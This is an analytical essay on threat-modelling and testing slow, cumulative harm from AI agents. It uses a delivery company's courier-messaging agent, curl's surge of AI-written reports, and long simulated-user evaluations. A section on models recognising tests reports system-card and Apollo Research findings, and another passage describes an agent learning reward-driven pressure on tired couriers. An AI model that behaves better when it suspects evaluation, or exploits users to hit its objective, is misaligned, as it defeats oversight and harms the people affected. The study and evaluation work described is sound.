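An ordinary threat model lists an actor, a capability, an action and a target. Suppose the delivery company worries that a thief could use its agent to steal couriers' bank details. The actor is the thief, the capability is the agent's access to payroll records, the action is copying them, and the targets are the couriers. Testers and engineers can use this list to decide what to try and what to block.

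For the agent's messages about extra jobs, the action entry is empty, because no message is harmful by itself. The capability entry contains only the ability to send text messages, which human dispatchers have always had. The actor is the delivery company, but it isn't attacking anybody, and nobody chose which couriers would end up exhausted. A reviewer who filled in the form honestly would probably conclude there was no threat.

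Real systems have done damage in this way. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. One category is "integration harm", in which a system causes harm where it is deployed even though it works as intended and nobody misuses or attacks it. Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to expected customer numbers, which gave workers constantly changing schedules, often at short notice. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system called ShotSpotter sent police out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then responded more slowly to 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest. The callers had no contact with ShotSpotter, so a threat model that covered only its users and targets would have left them out.

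Hoffmann excludes harms that rarely occur as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The cases show that a well-functioning system can do harm, but because of this exclusion they don't show how often the harm is gradual.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks on six dimensions. It labels gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents, and as "variable" on the other three. A tester can use these labels to sort risks, but not to decide what to measure or for how long.

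### Eleven entries for the courier agent

The replacement below keeps the route and the people affected, and drops the assumption that there must be a harmful action.

| Entry | What to write down | Courier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Who sets the agent's goal, and what the goal is | The delivery company, which wants open orders filled quickly |
| Channel | How the influence reaches people | Messages to the courier's phone, from the company that also assigns the jobs |
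| Dose and exposure | How strong the influence is, how often it comes and for how long | A polite suggestion, 12 times a shift, 250 shifts a year |
| Exposed group | Everyone affected, including people who never deal with the agent | 10,000 couriers, with the 2,000 new hires listed separately, and their families |
| Mechanism of accumulation | Why many small influences do more than one | Fatigue carries over between shifts, and the extra job becomes a habit |
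| Adverse outcome | One named harm and how to measure it | Exhaustion, by the same questionnaire every quarter |
| Baseline | The rate without the agent | 10% a quarter |
| Rate of recovery | How quickly the effect fades when the pressure stops | Unknown |
| Threshold | How much a person can bear before the outcome occurs | Unknown |
| Who could notice | Who has the information to see the harm | The company, from its overall figures |
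| Withdrawal | How to remove the agent, and what would remain | Switch it off depot by depot, then correct any routes that assume an extra delivery |

The company has to measure the two unknowns before it can say how long a test should last. For the dose, it can use raters' scores for frequency and intensity.

The entry on who could notice the harm should name a person. Expecting the couriers to complain is not enough, because only the company can see the overall rate. Someone there must have the job of checking it.

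Before launching the agent, the company should also plan how to withdraw it. Switching it off is easy in the first week, but after two years the company may have let its human dispatchers go and promised customers faster delivery, which would make it much more reluctant to stop.

### A simple model of burden and recovery

A small piece of arithmetic shows why the rate of recovery matters so much. Let *H*(*t*) be the burden a courier carries at the end of day *t*. A share *r* of the burden fades each day, and the day's messages add an amount *d*, which combines their strength and their number:

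*H*(*t*) = (1 − *r*)*H*(*t* − 1) + *d*

The model is illustrative. Nobody has fitted it to couriers, and its units are arbitrary.

The burden stops rising when each day's recovery equals each day's addition, that is, when *rH* = *d*. It therefore levels off at *d*/*r*. For a courier who starts with no burden,

*H*(*t*) = (*d*/*r*) × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*]

Suppose 5% of the burden fades each day (*r* = 0.05), and a courier becomes exhausted when the burden passes 0.5. If the messages add 0.02 a day, the burden levels off at 0.4, below the threshold. If they add 0.03, it rises toward 0.6 and crosses the threshold on day 35.

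At the higher dose, the burden is only 0.18 on day 7 and 0.46 on day 28, so an agent that exhausts people in five weeks would pass both a one-week test and a four-week trial.

A test must run longer when recovery is slow. The burden reaches 90% of its final level when (1 − *r*)^*t* falls to 0.1, which takes roughly 2.3/*r* days if *r* is small.

| Recovery per day | Share of the final level reached in one week | Days to reach 90% of the final level | Largest daily addition that never crosses 0.5 |
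|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 79% | 11 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 30% | 45 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 7% | 230 | 0.005 |

A one-week test is long enough to measure an effect that mostly disappears overnight, such as irritation at a badly timed message, but even six months is too short for an effect that fades by 1% a day.

Testers can't work out the final level from an early reading either. A burden of 0.18 on day 7 could come from 10% daily recovery and a safe final level of 0.35, or from 1% recovery and a final level of 2.7. To tell these apart, the company could stop the messages for some couriers who have received them for a few months and ask every few days how tired they are. The burden halves in about two weeks with 5% recovery and in about ten weeks with 1%.

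A test should also follow the couriers' real working pattern. With 5% recovery and an addition of 0.03 on working days, a courier who takes two days off each week never exceeds 0.45. An agent could pass a trial in a quiet month, when everyone takes those days off, and still exhaust couriers in December, when they work through them.

Short breaks can also mislead an evaluator. If a courier's burden has reached 0.6 and the messages stop, the burden falls below the threshold in four days. An evaluator who checked then would find no exhaustion, although more than 80% of the burden remained. If the messages resumed, the burden would cross the threshold again on the third day.

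### Where the model fails

The model uses the same recovery rate however tired people are, but an exhausted courier may sleep badly and recover more slowly. Suppose the recovery rate falls linearly from 5% a day at zero burden to zero at a burden of 1. Adding 0.02 a day, which seemed safe, then pushes the burden past the threshold within seven weeks. The burden never levels off, because recovery never removes more than 0.0125 a day. Tiredness can also slow the build-up, for instance if tired couriers mute the messages.

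Some losses don't fade, such as when a courier quits or ruins a knee. Without recovery, the burden grows by *d* every day and eventually crosses the threshold, however small *d* is. A daily cap would only delay this, so the company would have to limit the total dose.

People also recover at different rates. If half the couriers recover by 7% a day and half by 3%, the average is still 5%, and an addition of 0.02 looks safe. But the slower half's burden rises toward 0.67 and crosses the threshold on day 46. Without such differences, the model would predict that all or none of the couriers become exhausted, so it could not produce a rise from 10% to 12%. A safe limit should therefore be based on the people who recover slowly, not the average.

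### People who never chose the agent

Couriers work for the company that runs the agent, but in open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, the pressure often comes from strangers. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, read the bug reports and code changes that other people send in. AI has made both easy to produce, but maintainers still have to check them.

The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. Stenberg (2026), its founder and a lead developer, writes that more than 15% of the security reports it received in the past identified real vulnerabilities. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

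An evaluator could have caught those reports one at a time, because they were false. The reports that followed were mostly accurate, and they caused more work. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) explain that each report takes hours or days to process, and that the better ones take longer. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours. In his newsletter of 5 June 2026, he apologised that security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's changes. Displaced work like this is easier to measure than fatigue and would make a good second outcome in a threat model.

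The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July, which was close to a withdrawal test. Stenberg (2026) writes that they felt relief within a few days and went back to work they had neglected. They also took holidays that month, so the pause in reports may not be the only cause. When they reopened, the first report came within 30 minutes, but the surge they had feared did not follow. They received seven reports in the first week, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 8 August 2026. The break had not changed the source of the pressure, however, and by the newsletter of 5 September 2026 they had an "extensive queue" again.

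A queue also behaves differently from the burden in the simple model, because maintainers clear a certain number of reports a day rather than a fixed share of the backlog. If 1.2 reports arrive each day and maintainers can handle one, the backlog grows by 73 reports a year and never levels off.

Curl's users benefit from many of these reports. An Anthropic researcher using the company's AI scanner found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the maintainers fixed it in October. They later signed up for the scanner themselves, and on 5 November it sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, while three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 were real problems, though no user had ever run into most of them. By then the maintainers had begun handling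 less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping others would share the work.

Curl is not typical. Stenberg notes that other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in 2025. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects and found signs of AI involvement in 0.7% of those from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports as valid.

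*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 294 projects. In 2025 the projects received 6.8% more pull requests than the trend of the previous two years predicted. That is about 520 extra a week in total, or fewer than two per project. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers accepted was 18% lower than predicted. The study used a forecast as its baseline and had no comparison group, so these figures include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The number of new issues, which include bug reports, was lower than predicted, contrary to what the researchers expected.

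The average also hides large differences between projects. Kibana, one of the 294 projects, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller projects named code quality. Respondents from large projects estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were "low quality or AI-generated". This figure can't be used to measure dose because it counts low-quality and AI-generated changes together.

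Remedies can also change the pressure. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found that GitHub's AI code reviewer sped up the review of changes from human contributors, but that projects which adopted it received more submissions and had more work overall. In terms of the simple model, faster recovery brought a higher dose. Closing a project to outsiders lowers the dose, but Afroz and colleagues warn that it also turns away newcomers who might have become maintainers.

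It may be better to reduce the amount of pressure at its source. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The people who ran the scanner checked the findings instead of leaving that to the maintainers.

### Pressure on a whole society

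Each person who sends curl a report adds a little to a shared load. Researchers also study this problem by simulating agents that draw on a common resource. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process across an entire society.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to give those citizens a say. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and people also lose much of the income and bargaining power they use to steer these systems.

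No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A firm may replace its staff with AI only to keep up with competitors. People then stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making further replacement easier. The economy might grow, and people might even become richer, while they lose influence over its direction. In the worst case, they could no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even without a sudden collapse, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in such a collapse.

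Several entries in the threat model are easy to fill in at this scale. The source is competition, and the channel is ordinary hiring and investment. The baseline could be labour's share of American national income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% for over a century. Recovery is the most troubling entry. Societies correct themselves partly through votes, strikes and consumer choice, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all of these, so recovery would slow as the burden grew. The withdrawal entry is blank, because nobody could switch off AI across an economy the way the delivery company can switch off its agent. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

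In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both they and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and resist. Jedlička attributes this omission to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

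Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another, as when companies use economic power to shape the politics that might have restrained them. This explains how resistance could fail, but not how likely that is. Curl's maintainers resisted by ending rewards, closing for a month and changing their rules, and the reports kept coming. But a few maintainers have much less power than a government.

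Jedlička still sees danger, because the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke conflict and sudden social upheaval. The criticism is therefore a better reason to doubt a smooth, one-way decline than to dismiss the danger. A threat model for a whole society should include the forces that might slow or reverse the harm, though neither side has estimated how strong they are.

### Does intent belong in the model?

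None of the eleven entries covers whether anyone meant to cause harm. The delivery company might have designed the pressure, for example by telling its agent to keep asking until a courier agrees. The agent might also have learned it in training. If it was rewarded for accepted jobs, and couriers agree more readily late in a shift, it may send more messages then, although nobody wrote that rule. Or the pressure might be accidental, if two teams each added a sensible reminder without knowing about the other's.

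In each case, a courier could get the same 12 messages and carry the same burden, so the estimate of harm should not depend on intent. Evaluators who had to prove a motive before measuring exhaustion would miss the learned and accidental cases.

Intent is also hard to classify. Hoffmann divides harms into intentional and unintentional but describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in between. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This default is reasonable for sorting news reports, but a company being evaluated may hold the missing evidence, and it should not benefit from withholding it.

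A company's position on that spectrum can change while its agent stays the same. The pressure may be accidental in January, but if the company learns in April that the messages have raised exhaustion to 12% and leaves the settings alone, it has chosen to continue the pressure.

The threat model should still note how the pressure arose, alongside its source, because this affects the remedy. If the company designed the pressure, it can change the instructions, but evaluators should not rely on the company's own account of the results. If the agent learned to apply pressure, the company has to change what it rewards the agent for, because if it only bans one phrase, the agent may find another. If the pressure is an accident, someone needs the authority to limit the total number of messages from all teams.

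Evaluators can test whether an agent learned to apply pressure from its training objective without having to infer intent. They could train one copy of the agent to maximise accepted jobs and another to fill orders while protecting couriers' rest, then give both the same simulated shifts. If only the first sends more messages late in the shift, the objective is the likely cause.

Curl's maintainers likewise did not need to know why people were sending bad reports before they stopped offering rewards. The flow of reports dropped substantially at first, though the maintainers had also changed where people submit them, which may have contributed. By the spring the flow was higher than ever, still without rewards, so money cannot have been the only source of the pressure.

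## Can simulated long use reveal the harm before release?

Once the delivery company has a threat model, it could test the agent on simulated couriers before any real courier receives a message. No real courier gets tired in a simulation, and a year of shifts takes days to run. Such a test can show how an agent behaves over months, but it is much weaker evidence of how that behaviour affects people, because the designers have to build their own assumptions about people into it.

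### How a long simulation works

A simulated user is a program that plays the person using the agent. The simplest kind follows a script, so it can't react to anything the agent does. More often, a second language model writes the replies from a description of the person. In a long simulation, the user also needs a state that the agent can't see and that changes over time, such as a level of tiredness.

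A run for the courier agent would go like this:

1. The program creates a courier, for example a new hire who is short of money and recovers slowly.
2. The agent looks at the day's orders and its own notes, then sends its messages.
3. The model playing the courier accepts, declines or mutes them, depending partly on the hidden state.
4. A rule updates the courier's tiredness, adding some for each extra job and subtracting some for the night's rest.
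5. The agent's notes and the courier's tiredness carry over to the next day.
6. After the last day, a judge, which may be a person or another model, scores the whole run.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions in Chinese and English, uses a simulated user trained on what real users wrote. This simulated user has a hidden state that controls what it will disclose, so two companions that start from the same opening can end up in quite different conversations. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

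The number of simulated couriers who become exhausted depends largely on the tiredness rule, which the designers wrote. The agent determines only how many messages it sends, when, and to whom. A simulation is therefore useful for measuring how much pressure the agent applies, but it is a poor way to discover how real couriers would react to that pressure. The company can at least try several rules, with fast and slow recovery, and report all the results, not just the one it thinks most likely.

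### Scoring each step or the whole run

A step-level score grades each message or reply separately, and a trajectory-level score grades the whole run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome. It defines a trajectory as the sequence of an agent's observations, actions and rewards. That definition would leave out a courier's tiredness unless the agent observed it, so a test for slow harm also has to record conditions the agent doesn't observe.

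Suppose the company simulates three agents for nine weeks, and every message is polite and true.

| Agent | Messages per shift, week 1 to week 9 | Acceptable messages | Average per shift | First week above 15 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12 throughout | 100% | 12 | Never | 0 |
| Rising | 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 20 | 100% | 12 | Week 7 | +2 a week |
| Falling | 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 4 | 100% | 12 | Week 1 | −2 a week |

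The slope and the time to first threshold distinguish the three agents, which have the same step-level score and average. If the company had stopped after four weeks, the rising agent would have looked the gentlest, with an average of seven messages.

The slope is the usual straight-line fit,

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *y* is the score in week *t* and the bars mark averages. It can mislead when the path is curved. An agent that builds up to 20 messages in week 5 and drops back symmetrically by week 9 has a slope of zero.

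The time to first threshold has a different weakness, because some runs end before they reach it. Suppose one agent exhausts 10 of 100 simulated couriers, after an average of 20 days, and another exhausts 60, after an average of 40 days. Averaging only the runs that crossed the threshold would make the first agent look worse. Evaluators should instead report the share of couriers who had crossed the threshold by each date.

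### Running each simulated courier twice

Some simulated couriers will become exhausted whatever the agent does, because the designers gave them second jobs and poor sleep. To measure how much the agent adds to their exhaustion, the company should simulate each courier twice, once with the agent and once with a neutral one. The neutral agent should give the same information about orders, for instance in one list at the start of the shift, without urging anyone to take one. If the company instead compared the agent with no messages at all, it couldn't separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of knowing about the work.

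Suppose the company runs 1,000 simulated couriers this way.

| | Exhausted with the neutral agent | Not exhausted with the neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted with the courier agent | 90 | 30 |
| Not exhausted with the courier agent | 10 | 870 |

The rates are 12% and 10%, as in the original example. If the company had used different couriers for each agent, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. With pairs, only the 40 couriers whose outcomes differ matter, and the test statistic is

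*z* = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10)

or about 3.2. Chance alone would produce that only about 0.2% of the time.

The pairs also seem to show that the agent exhausted 30 couriers and spared 10, though some of these 40 would have differed anyway because a language model's replies vary at random. Running the neutral agent twice would show how many. No human trial or court can observe how the same person fares with each agent, as these simulations do. But the couriers are invented, so knowing which ones the agent exhausted won't help a real courier prove a claim.

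Researchers already use pairs for a related purpose. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) put 30 simulated people in growing distress through the same conversations with and without a delusional belief, to see how the belief affected a chatbot's safety. People who checked a sample recognised the intended level of distress well (a weighted kappa of 0.81) but recognised the presence of a delusion less reliably (0.57). A test for harm would have to change this design, which varies the user and keeps the chatbot's task constant, so that the task varies and the user stays the same.

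### Tests of delusion

Most recent work on long simulated conversations concerns chatbots that go along with a user's delusions. An early example is Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published in 2025. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that Paech used a model to judge simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour and found that every chatbot tested reinforced delusions. It also criticises Spiral-Bench and several later tests for using no real conversations between users and chatbots.

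Newer tests pay more attention to time. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulates a person who moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The researchers measured how long each chatbot took to recognise the psychosis, whether it kept to that view afterward, and whether it suggested the right help. The delay before recognition, a time to first threshold, varied considerably between models. Some chatbots' responses were also unstable over the conversation, which a test of single replies could not have shown. Because the simulated person gets worse by design, the test can show that a chatbot was slow to notice a decline, but not that it caused one.

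*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to testing for an effect on the user. The researchers gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, five of a real person's Reddit posts and had it talk in that person's style to three chatbots. They then tracked delusional language over the conversation. But language models tend to echo whatever they are talking to, so if the simulated user starts to sound deluded, GPT-5-nano may only be picking up the chatbot's style. The real person might have ended the conversation.

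### What developers test before release

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with each major release. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, in which a model grades whether replies break OpenAI's policies. It has since added simulated users who respond to the chatbot's messages in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

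These conversations last many turns, but OpenAI scores them by the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies. Suppose 100 conversations, each with 50 chatbot messages, contain 50 bad messages in total. The score is 99% whether 50 conversations have one bad message each or all 50 bad messages are in the same conversation. Isolated bad messages suggest occasional lapses, while a conversation full of them suggests that one kind of user can get the chatbot to break policy again and again.

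Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on a set of tests that included user wellbeing. Anthropic described the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, as mixed. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

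Both companies compare a new model mainly with an older one. This helps catch a decline, but a model can do better than its predecessor and still encourage people to rely on it. Comparing it with a deliberately neutral version would show how much it encourages reliance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) offers a rare comparison of simulated and real use. With simulated users, the model scored slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would look into "the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". Agreement between the two tests would have confirmed only what the chatbot writes, not whether anyone came to depend on it.

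### Memory and drift

An agent's behavior can also change during a long deployment without any update to the model, because what it stores about a person affects what it does next. The courier agent might note that one courier says yes whenever rent is due, and time its messages for those days. A test that wipes the agent's memory after each session would not detect this change.

Some test builders now let an agent's memory accumulate across sessions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a test set of 20 users, with an average of 25 sessions each, covering tasks such as travel, shopping and finance. The agent's memory and the state of its apps carry over from one session to the next, and nobody corrects them, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The test set is meant to measure how well assistants remember people and procedures, but a test for slow harm also needs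 memory and app state to carry over uncorrected.

Two other test sets test for sycophancy that comes from memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) covers personal agents that modify themselves as they run and may store a concession after giving in to a user once. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) warns against simply making the agent ignore its memory, since people often want it to consider their preferences. Both test what an agent says or stores, so they help explain how drift could start rather than how much harm it does.

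The company could measure drift in the courier agent by saving its memory after 1, 30 and 90 simulated days, loading each version into an identical copy of the agent, and giving all three copies the same new shift with the same courier. Repeating the shift many times would show whether any difference between the copies is more than chance. If the 90-day copy reliably sends more messages, its memory is the reason, because nothing else differs.

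### When many people have agents

A simulation with one person and one agent can also miss harm that depends on several agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that acted for everyone in a group with a team of agents, one for each person. The 77 scenarios covered four settings where people shared something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue of software changes.

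In the budget setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. The agents could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Part of the trouble was that the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

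In the group orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs was the message in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking.

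Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failures with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded. When they reran the same failures with no change, 46% succeeded by luck, so much of the improvement did not come from the block.

Separate agents are not always worse than a single agent. In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents with firmer instructions about booking urgent patients succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions. Opus 5 teams in the clinic also did better when their agents could not message each other, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

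The results matter for a courier who works for three delivery companies, because simulating each company's agent separately would miss their combined effect. But the scenarios last only a night or a morning, and Paliskara and colleagues deliberately made resources scarce. The results show that a group can lose out when every agent serves its own user, but they don't show that the loss builds up over time. Some of the failures also involved acts that a grader could mark as bad. Depending on the model, agents made at least one change that went against the person's request in 65% to 77% of the team runs for orders and bookings.

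### Do simulated users behave like people?

Researchers comparing simulated users with real ones mostly find the simulated ones too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulators cooperated too readily, all wrote in much the same style and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

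In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), conversations with real people and with simulated users had similar numbers of turns and words. But the simulated users said "please", "thank you" or similar in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Telling them to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps. *TRACER* (2026) reports that in customer service, real people are terse and give information bit by bit, while simulated users tend to explain everything at once in tidy sentences without typos.

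An agreeable simulator makes the agent look better than it is in most tests, but in a test of steady pressure it could distort the result in either direction. If simulated couriers accepted twice as many extra jobs as real ones, they would lose twice as much rest, and the company would overestimate the harm. But simulated couriers who never get fed up might also report no distress, which would lead the company to underestimate the harm.

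Evaluators also can't assume that simulated people react the way real ones do from one turn to the next. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an attempt to extend a human study with 270 simulated conversations. The researchers gave the simulators 14 examples of things real participants said. The assistant was less likely to give the correct answer when real participants thought aloud, but more likely to when simulated participants did. The researchers concluded that the full simulations differed too much from real conversations, so they tested their idea by altering and replaying single turns from real participants instead.

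None of these comparisons covers weeks of use, which a simulation of slow harm has to reproduce. Existing human trials could be used to test whether it does. Kirk and colleagues found that over a month, people became less engaged by a friendly chatbot but more attached to it. A simulator with no access to those results should reproduce both trends. If its simulated users become steadily more enthusiastic, or don't change, it has failed, even if each sentence sounds natural. Passing would only partly support using it for couriers, who are under a different kind of pressure.

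People should do some of this checking. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used language models both to simulate users and to label their reactions, and its text checks involved no human coders. If the simulating and labeling models make the same mistakes about people, their outputs will agree and both will be wrong.

A bigger simulation doesn't solve this problem. Running 1,000 simulated couriers twice for 90 shifts would involve about 2.2 million messages. If writing, answering and judging each message took 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the run would use about 2.2 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read by the model and $40 per million written, so the run would cost between $17,000 and $86,000. A company with 10,000 couriers could afford that, but it would get only a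 more precise estimate of how simulated couriers respond. If real couriers respond differently, the bigger run wouldn't reduce the error caused by that difference.

### When the agent recognises the test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would with real people. OpenAI looked for signs of this when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning referred to a possible test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models.

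In the replay, Astra also received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. That is some reassurance, but a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them in writing. According to the same card, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had.

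Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates. In its tests for deception and sabotage, 41% to 51% of samples from Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Long simulations give an agent more chances to notice that it is being tested. If it had a 1% chance of noticing in each of 90 sessions, independently, it would have a 60% chance of doing so at least once. It might also write its suspicion in its notes, which would affect every later session. Evaluators should search both its notes and its reasoning for signs of suspicion.

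An agent's ability to recognise a test matters most when it has a reason to hide its behaviour. An agent that has learned to send more messages late in a shift may treat this as good service and do it as readily in a test as at work. But a model trained to avoid fostering dependence could recognise a wellbeing test, which often has a lonely user and a leading question, and be unusually careful. Such tests are easier to recognise when the simulated user writes in polite, essay-like prose. To measure how realistic its replays were, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run out of a pair. The model picked the replay 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Evaluators could run the same comparison for simulated couriers, using real messages from couriers who have agreed to it.

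### What a pass and a fail justify

A failing result is most useful when it concerns the agent's own conduct. If the courier agent sends more and more messages as the weeks pass, or concentrates on couriers who find it hard to refuse, the company has learned something about the agent that doesn't depend on how tired the simulated couriers got. It should repeat the run with a different simulator to check that the pattern isn't a quirk of the first. If the pattern remains, the company can change the agent before release without waiting for a human trial.

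When an agent fails only because simulated couriers became exhausted, the result is weaker evidence, since the designers wrote the rule that produced the exhaustion. The result gives the company a reason to run a human trial and suggests which couriers to include. The company should not announce on this evidence that the agent will exhaust 200 people a quarter, and a court should not accept it as proof that the agent did.

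A pass justifies less than a fail does. Suppose 30% of agents like this one cause slow harm, and a simulation catches 60% of the harmful ones but also fails 20% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them. A fail would then raise the chance that the agent is harmful from 30% to 56%, while a pass would lower it only to 18%. That may be low enough to try the agent on a few hundred willing new hires, with a comparison group and a way to stop the trial, but it is too high to let the agent message all 10,000 couriers without checking further for harm.

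The company should also publish the conditions under which the agent passed: how many simulated days the test ran, which recovery rates it assumed, whether couriers also dealt with other companies' agents, and how often the agent mentioned a test.

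## How can the harm be found after release, and when should it force action?

An agent that passes its simulations can still harm people, so the delivery company has to keep checking for harm once real couriers receive the messages. It can count couriers who show signs of trouble, collect complaints, or compare couriers who receive the messages with couriers who don't. It should also decide which result would make it change the agent before it sees the figures, because afterward it can always find a reason to wait longer.

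### Counting people who show signs of trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
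|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users covers only explicit ones.

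OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such low figures a great deal, and that it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. At that error rate, five of every seven users counted in the first row would have been flagged wrongly.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how long heightened attachment lasts. If the same people showed it every week, 0.15% of regular users would be affected over a year, which would suggest a lasting condition in a small group. If different people showed it each week, 7.8% would be affected, which would suggest brief episodes in a large group.

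OpenAI also estimated that a model update had led to 65% to 80% fewer ChatGPT replies that fell short of its policies. This estimate covers only what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users were in distress afterwards.

### Influence in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of undue influence. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really the user's own, or to actions that conflict with the user's values.

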